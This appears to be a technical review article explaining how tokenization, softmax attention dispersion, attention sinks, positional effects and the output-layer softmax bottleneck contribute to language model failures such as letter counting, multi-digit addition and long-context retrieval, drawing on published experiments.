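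| Model | Trained on CUTE alone | CUTE as 1% of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in all 12 layers | 94.0 | 31.2 |
| Bytes in the first and last layers, words in the 10 between | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| The same, but attention covers bytes in every layer | 64.0 | 23.9 |
| The same, but the MLPs cover bytes in every layer | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Subword tokens | 35.5 | 23.1 |

The gap between 94.0 and 35.5 is the best evidence that tokenization matters. Byte-level models do more computation per word, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The 24-layer subword model had about four times the parameters and four times the text of the 12-layer byte model and still scored only 46.4, compared with 97.5 for the 24-layer byte model.

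But removing tokens alone was not enough. The model with ten word-level layers received every letter as input and scored zero, well below the subword model. Restoring byte-level attention in those ten layers raised the score to 64.0, while restoring only the byte-level MLPs raised it to 1.4. Attention moves information between positions, so a model apparently needs to compare letters with each other throughout its layers, not just process them at the start and end.

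In these experiments, this second weakness, caused by word-level layers, mostly disappeared with more parameters and text, but the weakness caused by tokens remained. After training on CUTE alone, nearly all the 24-layer hierarchical models scored above 90, while the subword model stayed at 46.4.

In the more realistic mix, where letter tasks were rare in training, even the 24-layer byte model scored only 55.8, against 33.1 for the subword model. Two hierarchical byte models, each with 18 of its 24 layers at word level, did worse than the subword model. Replacing subword tokens with bytes therefore removed only part of the failure in this mix.

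Edman and Fraser also cite a kind of natural experiment from earlier work, in which ordinary subword models scored nearly 100% on similar tasks in Amharic after seeing a few examples. The models had been trained on very little Amharic, but their tokenizers typically contain no merges for its script, so the models process it byte by byte. The same model can therefore be excellent at handling letters in Amharic but poor at it in English, even though English is its best language.

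Together, these results indicate that tokenization is a main cause of poor letter manipulation in small models with little practice. Whether this extends to counting is uncertain, because CUTE doesn't test counting. Counting a letter only requires adding up its occurrences in each token, while swapping two letters also requires their order, and Uzan and Pinter found that token length matters mainly for position.

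### Letter counts that never reach the answer

Datta and colleagues used probes to find letter information inside a model, so tokens don't keep it out altogether. Their results also show where it gets lost. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes read the count of a letter within a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers, and at the word's last token they still reliably recovered the count for the whole word. The model had therefore stored facts about each token and combined them across the word, as in Boman's sum.

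Accuracy dropped below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The count was also readable for words the model got wrong.

To see what happened next, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the vector at an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. The last layers shifted the output toward a default answer. Qwen2.5-3B output "1" almost every time, and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30% on average. LLaMA 3.2 3B's answers were spread almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding rise was about 7%. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns. Activation patching gave some support to this finding, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely.

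Datta and colleagues describe this as suppression of the correct answer by a "negative circuit". The term may be too strong. Probabilities sum to one, so a layer that boosts a default answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including the correct one. They measure the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one, and this gap can't show whether the model specifically suppresses the correct count or just strongly favors "1".

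On either reading, missing letter information was not the immediate cause of these models' errors. Tokenization may still have contributed during training, by making it hard for the models to learn to use the counts. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar gap when models count repeated tokens, which tokenization doesn't hide.

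### How newer models handle letters

Most of the scores above come from models from 2024 or earlier, and later models do better. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models on counting the characters in a string. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 69.8% of the time, the 9-billion model 88.0% and the 27-billion model 95.8%. The study also included Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and several of the models tested were nearly perfect at identifying whether a word contains a given letter.

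Some errors still follow token boundaries. Gemma 4 31B counted 11 characters in "undeclared", which has 10. Its tokenizer splits the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared", and nearly all off-by-one errors on English words involved tokens of several characters. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy on the longest words from 46.2% to 75%, but Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%) when recognizing palindromes after four examples.

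The hardest task by far was copying the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right, and most of the others got almost none. Larni and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of keeping count over thousands of characters. Tokenization makes this harder, but a person counting by eye would struggle too. The study tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so its results do not cover the strongest systems of 2026.

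*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested two smaller commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and five Qwen3 models on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the New York Times. Players make words from seven letters and must always include one particular letter. Across 39 combinations of model and settings, no final answer contained a word with a letter outside the seven. That would be very unlikely if the models had no access to spelling.

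The models also missed valid words. GPT-5-mini found 68% of them at best, and the largest Qwen3 model found 23%. Nearly all the setups missed "data", "loll" and "acai", which more than 80% of human players found. Tuck and Verma suspect that models rely on how plausible a word looks and pass over words with unusual spelling. They also found that tokenizer design could not account for the gains from larger Qwen3 models.

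### Why the grouping of digits matters for addition

Numbers go through the same tokenizer as words, and early models split them inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show that GPT-3's vocabulary had a token for nearly every multiple of ten but lacked many other three-digit numbers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI switched to a fixed rule that splits a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. People start from the right when they put commas in long numbers, and this difference affects how well the models add.

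| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5's accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

When 8302080 and 3529456 are split into three-digit groups from the right, each group of the sum comes from adding the two matching groups, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, then 302 + 529 = 831, then 8 + 3 = 11. With groups from the left, the groups no longer match whenever the sum has more digits than the numbers being added. Here the first group of each number gives 830 + 352 = 1182, or 1183 with the carry, which is too long for one group, so its last digit has to move into the next one.

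Singh and Strouse forced the grouping by adding commas and tested the March 2023 versions of both models on 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. GPT-3.5's error rate fell from 24.4% to 2.2%, a drop of about nine-tenths. Several checks tied the improvement to the grouping itself:

- Other separators, such as "#" or "$", worked about as well as commas, so the familiar look of "8,302,080" was not the reason.
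- Separators that kept the groups starting from the left did not help, even though they added just as many tokens. Extra tokens, and the extra computation that comes with them, were therefore not the reason either.
- Problems that needed more carrying were no harder than others, so ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the errors.

GPT-3.5's errors followed a pattern. When the sum had more digits than either number, the model was right only 8.25% of the time with digits grouped from the left. In almost all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which has to move from the first group into the second, was wrong. When the sum had the same number of digits as the longer number, the direction of grouping made little difference.

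This is stronger evidence than any of the separated-letter tests, because the explanation predicts which problems a model will fail and even which digit it will get wrong. But it still comes from changing the input to models that were already trained. Singh and Strouse say the "gold experiment" would be to train the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers, which they considered too expensive for academic researchers.

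As with counting letters, writing out intermediate steps largely made up for the effect of tokenization. When the prompt's examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite each problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the problems already had commas. Asking for commas only in the answer helped much less. The effect of tokenization was weaker in the June 2023 GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume was a smaller model. These models all date from 2023, so their accuracy figures don't show how well current models add.

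Giving every digit its own token, as PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama did, avoids misaligned groups. Sean McLeish and colleagues argued in 2024 that grouping isn't the only problem, because transformers also have trouble keeping track of where each digit sits in a long number. They trained small transformers that read one digit at a time and added a signal marking each digit's place in its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, far beyond what models with standard position signals managed.

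The two explanations are compatible. Column addition works only if the model matches digits with the same place value, and it can fail to do so because the groups don't line up or because it has lost track of positions. *IGC* (2025) describes how both problems occur together in Llama 3.1 8B, which also groups digits in threes from the left. Whether the first token stands for thousands or millions depends on how many digits follow, so the model has to work out the number's length before it can determine any token's place value.

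## Does the softmax in attention cause failures on long inputs?

Transformers lose accuracy on inputs longer than those in training, even when every digit has its own token. One well-known explanation is dispersion, in which softmax attention weights spread more thinly as the input grows. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that dispersion must eventually happen. They conclude that transformers use softmax in a way that cannot support robust reasoning on all possible inputs.

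### Why attention weights shrink as the input grows

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a head gives $n$ items the scores $e_1, \dots, e_n$, all between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$. Call the difference $\delta = M - m$ the spread. The softmax may also divide the scores by a temperature $\theta$, where a lower temperature favors the top score more strongly. Item $k$ then gets the weight

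$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{e_k/\theta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{e_j/\theta}}$$

The numerator is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. This gives an upper limit on the weight, and swapping $M$ and $m$ gives a lower one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

If $\delta$ and $\theta$ stay fixed while $n$ grows, every weight must shrink like $1/n$.

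How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across its attention heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. For a given spread, the top item does best when all its rivals have the minimum score. At a temperature of 1, its weight is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

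| Number of items | Weight at the average spread (5.69) | Weight at the widest spread (14.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 131,072 | 0.2% | 95% |

A head with the average spread loses most of its focus within a few thousand tokens, while one with the widest spread could keep nearly all of it. The average may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can look something up, since a few sharp heads might be enough. But competing tokens in real text usually score above the minimum, so real weights will be lower than those in the table.

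Veličković and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers under four assumptions: the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous functions, the temperature stays above zero, and each head attends to the whole input. The attention scores then stay within fixed limits at any input length, so every head must disperse at some length. The theorem doesn't establish whether that length is a thousand tokens or a trillion. It also doesn't cover heads that attend only to a nearby window, or position encodings that subtract an ever larger penalty from more distant tokens. It doesn't apply to the softmax over the vocabulary either, because the vocabulary doesn't grow with the input.

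### What happens when researchers sharpen the attention?

To study dispersion in isolation, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the item with the highest priority in a set and name its class. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items. The network was right 98.6% of the time on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 22.6% on 4,096, and its attention spread out as the sets grew.

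If thinly spread attention weights cause these errors, lowering the temperature should fix them. The researchers tried an "adaptive temperature", which requires no retraining and lowers $\theta$ when a head's weights are spread out. Accuracy on 4,096 items rose only from 22.6% to 24.9%, and the largest gain at any size was about four percentage points. Lowering the temperature helps only if the right item already has the highest score, and in large sets it often didn't.

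The same formula failed when they simply added it to Gemma 2B, because numbers often take up several tokens, all of which a head then has to attend to. When they also used the formula during fine-tuning, the model beat an ordinary fine-tuned version on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. This result is better evidence about language models, although fine-tuning also let the model adapt its scores to the new formula.

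Mohsenvand (2026) takes sharpening to its limit in *Attention at Absolute Zero* by setting the temperature to zero. A layer then keeps only the highest-scoring candidate and any that tie with it, so lower-scoring candidates cannot dilute the result. In one test, based on the card game SET, a layer has to tell whether two cards on the table complete a set with the card in hand. Six layers trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy on tables of 364. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. At zero temperature it was 99.8%. The weights never changed, so dispersion accounts for nearly all of this failure.

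Mohsenvand found a similar result on the highest-priority task, using a network that compares items directly. For each item, the network counts the rivals with a higher priority, and it picks the item that has none. A version trained with a soft count fell to 42% accuracy on sets of 4,096 items. With the same weights read at zero temperature, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested, up to 16,384 items, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the errors came from the soft count.

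But that network doesn't use ordinary softmax attention. Mohsenvand also retrained the kind of network Veličković and colleagues used and evaluated it at zero temperature, which removes dispersion altogether. It was still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items.

The remaining fault was poor resolution. The network's scores rose with priority, but each class also had its own small offset, worth between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. Among 16 items, neighboring priorities are about 60 thousandths apart on average, so such an offset rarely matters. Among 4,096 items, they are about a quarter of a thousandth apart, so the offset often determines which item scores highest. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy on these sets to within half a point. This also suggests that adaptive temperature achieved so little because it sharpened scores that were already in the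 wrong order.

Mohsenvand identifies another fault that zero temperature doesn't fix, in networks that run the same layer in a loop. On a graph-search task, the right answer led its rivals by a margin of about 15 at the depths seen in training. At greater depths, small errors carried from loop to loop cut the margin to between 4.4 and −0.6, and the network gives the wrong answer when the margin is below zero. Standard transformers don't reuse their layers this way, so this fault is weaker evidence about ordinary language models.

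### Does training with a different kind of attention help?

Retraining gives a more direct test. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, changing only the attention function. One alternative, entmax, gives a weight of exactly zero to every token that scores below a threshold. The number of irrelevant tokens can then grow without reducing the weight on the relevant ones.

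Another alternative keeps the softmax but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with $\log n$. If the factor is $\log n$ itself, the weight of the top item in the earlier example becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-\delta}}$$

For any $\delta$ above 1, this approaches one as the input grows, so the head's attention sharpens instead of dispersing. The theorem doesn't rule out this sharpening because it assumes a fixed temperature.

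The table shows how often each model retrieved a single fact hidden in filler text.

| Attention function | 2K tokens (as in training) | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Entmax | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Softmax scaled with length | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

At 16K tokens, sparsity alone recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, while a softmax that adjusts to input length recovered most of it. This suggests that the fixed temperature, more than the softmax function itself, was the main cause of this failure. On a harder version of the test, the best of the four models reached only 25.4% accuracy at 8K tokens, so something else limited all of them.

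The input length a softmax model can handle also depends on the task. In the same study, small softmax models trained on sequences of 64 tokens got 97.8% right on a recall task at 64 times that length, but could not sort lists twice as long as those in training. Entmax sorted those lists with 99.3% accuracy, while the length-scaled softmax got none right. At eight times the training length, every method scored zero on sorting. Position encoding also mattered, and one combination worked best with every attention function tested.

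Another remedy corrects the output of attention and leaves the weights unchanged. When a head averages over more tokens, its output vector tends to get shorter but may still point in roughly the right direction. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) rescales the vector to a standard length after the attention step. The original 2017 transformer also normalized after each step, but later designs usually normalize before each step because that makes training more stable.

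Zsámboki and colleagues trained many small models with varied settings. Those that normalized after attention generally did better on longer inputs when finding the highest-priority item, matching nested brackets, and listing the tokens missing from a sequence. On two other artificial languages, results were mixed. The models had at most two layers, but the results show that dispersed attention doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because a later step can restore a weak signal.

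### Can softmax also be too sharp?

In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) blame softmax for the opposite fault, concentrating attention too much. They trained small transformers, most with 22.5 million parameters, to judge statements such as "Every number in the sequence is positive". The training numbers came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all were between −3 and 3. When a test sequence contained a value like 70, the model put almost all its attention on that number and ignored any negative ones. It still classified single numbers correctly as positive or negative, so it had the information it needed.

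Their analysis uses the same formula for $w$ as above, except that $\delta$ is now the gap between the top score and its closest rival. They say a gap of about 4 brings the top weight close to one. That holds only for short inputs: the formula guarantees 78% with 16 items, but only 22% with 200. Rewriting it shows how one function can produce both faults:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\delta - \ln(n-1))}}$$

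Attention collapses onto one token when the gap $\delta$ is much larger than the logarithm of the number of competing tokens, and disperses when it is much smaller. Both papers can therefore be right about their own tests. But the softmax alone doesn't determine which failure occurs, because that also depends on the scores the model has learned and on how far the test inputs differ from the training data.

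Naim and colleagues' own results suggest that training can prevent the collapse. After fine-tuning on the task, Llama 3.1 8B still failed on sequences longer than those in training, but it handled large numbers correctly with its ordinary softmax, which weakens their claim that collapse is a "fundamental architectural limitation".

Their replacement for softmax, which lets weights grow more slowly than exponentially, reduced errors on both large values and long sequences. They trained two language models with 114 million parameters and report better benchmark scores for the new function. The softmax version scored 25.5% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the new function would perform against a well-trained softmax model.

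### Attention sinks: a better-supported claim about softmax

The evidence that softmax causes attention sinks is stronger. In many transformers, a large number of heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. This may be useful, and it isn't itself a wrong answer. A head often has nothing to add at a given position, but its weights must still sum to one, so they have to go somewhere harmless. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, reacts to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text.

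Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turns this idea into a theorem. The task contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the trigger and the tokens before it, leaving out the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. For a model with one attention layer, the argument runs as follows:

1. Away from the trigger, the head's weights still sum to one, so they have to fall on some tokens.
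2. If much of the weight falls on ordinary tokens, the head can output zero only by erasing those tokens' content.
3. The head processes content the same way at every position, so this content would also be missing at the trigger, where the average needs it.
4. A model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start marker, which carries no content.

Ran-Milo also proves that a layer with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. As predicted, trained softmax models developed sinks, and otherwise identical ReLU models did not. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position. The task is artificial, but it closely matches the on-and-off behavior of the head in Gemma 7B.

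Experiments on larger models also support the explanation that sinks let a head switch itself off. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, so a head can switch off without a sink. In models with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, even though the models still used softmax. When the researchers kept the gate from going below 0.5, so that heads could not fully switch off, the share was 45.1%.

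Softmax alone doesn't produce strong sinks, however. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models based on a 7-billion-parameter design and measured a "sink ratio", which reflects how many heads have a strong sink. Cutting the size of each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the ratio from 46.0% to 4.1%. They argue that small heads have too few dimensions to separate the sink from other tokens.

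Sinks often occur with extreme activations, which are huge values in the internal vectors of a few tokens, usually the sinks themselves. Both teams separated the two, although researchers had suspected that one depends on the other.

| Study | Model | Size of extreme activations | Sink measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Unchanged | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| | Gate on each head's output | 94 | 4.8% |
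| | Gate on the values a head reads | 125 | 29.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Unchanged | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| | Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% |
| | Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 153 | 61.0% |

The two studies measure sinks differently, so their percentages are not comparable. Within each study, though, extreme activations can fall by about 85% or more while much or all of the sink remains. A fix that removes extreme activations therefore doesn't necessarily remove the sink.

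It is less clear whether sinks harm performance on long inputs. Qiu and colleagues trained their gated and ungated models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two scored almost the same on RULER, a set of long-input tests, with 79.8 for the gated model and 79.5 for the ungated one. A large gap appeared only after the researchers used a method called YaRN to stretch the models' position encoding to cover longer texts. The gated model then scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 for the ungated one. Stretching also lowered the ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens to 37.9, while the gated model still scored 72.9.

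The gate thus seems to have made the model more tolerant of a changed position encoding. But the gate changed other things too, including training stability, so the result can't be credited to the missing sink alone. The sink percentages and the long-input scores also come from different training runs.

Sinks are also evidence that trained softmax heads can keep their attention from dispersing over long inputs, at least when the target is always the same token. In one layer of the ungated model, heads gave an average of 83% of their attention to the first token. For a single head to give it 83% on a 4,096-token input, the first token's score must be about 9.9 higher than the others'.

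### Lost in the middle

Models can also miss a fact because of where it appears in a long input. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions along with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was 75.8% when that document came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. The model scored 56.1% with no documents, which was better than when the answer was in the tenth.

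Dispersion doesn't predict this pattern, because the input was about equally long wherever the answer was, so each token competed for attention with about the same number of others. An attention sink on the first token doesn't readily explain it either, because that token comes before all 20 documents and contains none of the answers.

One rival explanation is the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Information from an early token can reach the end of the text by more routes than information from a later one, because more positions can relay it. In a three-layer model reading ten tokens, 55 routes lead from the first token to the final position, 21 from the fifth and only one from the tenth. Xinyi Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the mask therefore favors early tokens, increasingly so in deeper models, while common position encodings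 favor recent ones. Together, these two biases could leave tokens in the middle with less influence.

Liu and colleagues' results for Flan-UL2 fit this account. Flan-UL2 uses softmax attention like the other models, but it reads its input with an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other. On inputs no longer than those in its training, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions. On longer inputs, its accuracy dipped at the middle positions. Flan-UL2 also differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in its position encoding and training data, so the comparison can't show that the mask was responsible.

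Training data can change the pattern without changing the architecture. In 2024, Shengnan An and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on questions about facts placed throughout long texts, and its recall became much more even across positions. In 2025, Nikolaus Salvatore and colleagues trained small models from scratch on memory tasks. Models trained to recall a whole list were better at recalling early items, those trained to recall only the latest items were better at late ones, and those trained on a mix of the two tasks showed the dip in the middle. The mask and the position encoding may make some positions harder to use, but these results suggest that training largely determines how much of that difficulty remains.

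## Does the softmax in the output layer cause false or repetitive text?

Dispersion doesn't affect the softmax in the output layer, but that layer has its own suspected fault, the softmax bottleneck. The layer computes far more scores than there are numbers in its input vector. The smallest GPT-2, for example, computes 50,257 scores from 768 numbers. Yang, Dai and colleagues worked out how this limits the probabilities a model can give in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), and later papers attribute both false and repetitive text to the limit.

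### Why a narrow output layer cannot express every distribution

The output layer stores a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden vector $h$ that the last layer computes for the context. Suppose $d = 2$ and the vocabulary has only four words, whose vectors are the rows of $W$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{matrix} \text{king} \\ \text{queen} \\ \text{man} \\ \text{woman} \end{matrix}$$

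If $h = (a, b)$, the scores are $a+b$ for "king", $a-b$ for "queen", $-a+b$ for "man" and $-a-b$ for "woman". The scores for "king" and "woman" always add up to zero, and so do those for "queen" and "man". After the softmax, this means that

$$P(\text{king}) \cdot P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{queen}) \cdot P(\text{man})$$

The layer can still strongly favor a single word. With $h = (3, 3)$, "king" gets 99.5%. But it can't give "king" and "woman" 50% each, because the left side would be 0.25 and the right side zero. If those are the true probabilities, the lowest loss comes from $h = (0, 0)$, which gives all four words 25%. A program that samples from these probabilities picks a wrong word half the time.

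The general argument uses a table of scores with one row per context and one column per token. This table is the product of two matrices that are only $d$ wide, so its rank, the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows, is at most $d$. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one:

$$\text{rank}(\log P) \le d + 1$$

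The limit in the example is 3, but a table for four words can have a rank of 4. If the true table's rank is above $d + 1$, the model must get at least one context wrong, however good its other layers are.

Yang and colleagues could only hypothesize that natural language exceeds this limit, since nobody knows the true probabilities of natural language. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, made a rough estimate by counting which token follows each sequence of four tokens in several text collections. Approximating the resulting tables with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions. Most models have fewer dimensions than that, so some error seems unavoidable. The estimate doesn't show how much this error affects the text that models generate.

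### From poor probabilities to wrong words

*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) uses a prompt in which a jester must choose whether to bow first to a woman or a king. The prompt stops just before naming the choice, so the next word should be "woman" or "king", but GPT-2 may rank "queen" second. Models tend to arrange the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" in a parallelogram, because contexts that favor "queen" over "king" usually favor "woman" over "man" too.

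Chang and McCallum proved that linear relations like this one can prevent some groups of words from being the most probable words together. A wider layer makes other arrangements possible, but it doesn't help if training keeps the words in a parallelogram. In three dimensions, the four words could sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and then any two of them could be the two most probable. In real models the relation is only approximate, so the right distribution may be possible but hard to learn.

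### Why cutting off unlikely tokens helps

Most programs use truncation sampling, which discards unlikely tokens and samples from the rest. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced one form, nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* why truncation, which discards low-probability tokens, can work. Suppose a model always gives each token at least 95% of its true probability. The tokens that can come next then get at least 95% in total, which leaves at most 5% for all the tokens that can't. Discarding every token with a probability of 5% or less therefore removes all the impossible ones, along with some good ones. This holds whatever causes the model's errors, so the success of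 truncation is not in itself evidence that the softmax bottleneck causes them.

Their experiment provides more specific evidence. For each token, their method checks whether a well-trained model could have produced the same output even if the token's true probability were zero. If so, the method rejects the token because it may be a by-product of the bottleneck. In a toy model with one dimension and three tokens, the method rejects a token with a probability of 33% and keeps one with 17%, which no probability cutoff could do.

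On GPT-2, with settings that keep only a few tokens, this method scored about two to three points out of 100 higher than an ordinary cutoff on similarity to human text at all four model sizes. Using more information from the output matrix raised the score further. Human raters preferred the method only narrowly, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. The bottleneck therefore seems to cause some of GPT-2's errors, but correcting for it improved the text only slightly.

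In newer models, the choice of cutoff has little effect on accuracy for questions with checkable answers. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) compared truncation rules on math and science questions, using open models such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b. Different rules nearly always produced different text, but accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs of rules for which they measured it.

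### Does a higher rank make a better model?

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which averages several distributions computed from different hidden vectors and can therefore exceed the rank limit. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the mixture lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 57 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely words.

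In *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) tested whether the higher rank was responsible by training networks with different output functions from several random starting points. One function came from *Sigsoftmax* (2018), another attempt to break the bottleneck.

| Output function | Rank of the log-probability table | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
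|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 |
| SigSoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 |
| Generalized SigSoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 |
| Softmax after a learned adjustment of the scores | 496 | 56.80 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 |

Raising the rank from 402 to 8,904 brought no significant improvement, while the learned adjustment barely changed the rank but helped slightly. The mixture worked, but apparently not just because of its higher rank. Parthiban and colleagues suspect that its training settings also gave it an advantage. Another explanation, from Chang and McCallum, is that the mixture helps with particular groups of words, an effect that the rank of the whole table doesn't measure.

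Godey and colleagues ran a similar test on transformers. They froze several trained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top of them, using about 150 million tokens. Performance clearly worsened only when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Many large models have several thousand dimensions, so by this test the output layer isn't a major limit for them. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. The output layers of the smallest ones deteriorated around the same time, but this correlation can't show which change caused the other.

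### Could the damage happen during training?

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) attribute the problem to how the output layer affects learning rather than to what it can express. They first prove that, for any vocabulary size, two dimensions are enough to approximate the most likely token's correct probability as closely as desired. For example, if all the token vectors lie on a circle, a hidden vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the hidden vector raises that token's probability. The bottleneck therefore doesn't have to affect greedy decoding.

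During training, each prediction produces an error for every token in the vocabulary, namely its predicted probability minus 1 if it was the actual next token and minus 0 if not. The error vector $p - y$ must pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the model:

$$\nabla_h L = W^\top (p - y)$$

This compresses tens of thousands of numbers into $d$. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, the lost part of the error vector was about 95% to 99% as long as the whole vector.

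When 95% to 99% of the gradient's length is lost, the surviving part is still about 14% to 31% as long as the original, rather than 1% to 5%. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular. The surviving part is the exact gradient for the hidden vector, so the calculation contains no mistake. It is not yet known whether models would learn faster with a wider output layer.

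Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same transformer layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, but the rank of the output layer varied from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. Even increasing the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

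These gains continue well past the threshold of 1,000 found in 2024. The gradient explanation can account for this, because the frozen models in the earlier test had already been trained with a full-width layer. But a low rank also limits what a model can express, so comparing the eight models doesn't separate the two effects.

Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer 576 dimensions wide can express this language almost perfectly. It learned the pattern easily with small vocabularies, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried. A larger vocabulary also means fewer examples of each symbol, though with 131,072 symbols each one still appeared about 300 times on average.

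Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests the explanation on ordinary text. It adds a second output layer that can copy a token from earlier in the text, which gives the training error another route back into the model. This lowered the loss by 0.031 in a model with 135 million parameters. Blocking the new route but keeping the copying layer reduced the gain to 0.008, about a quarter of the original. The copying layer brought no gain in models that read bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the dimension of the hidden vector.

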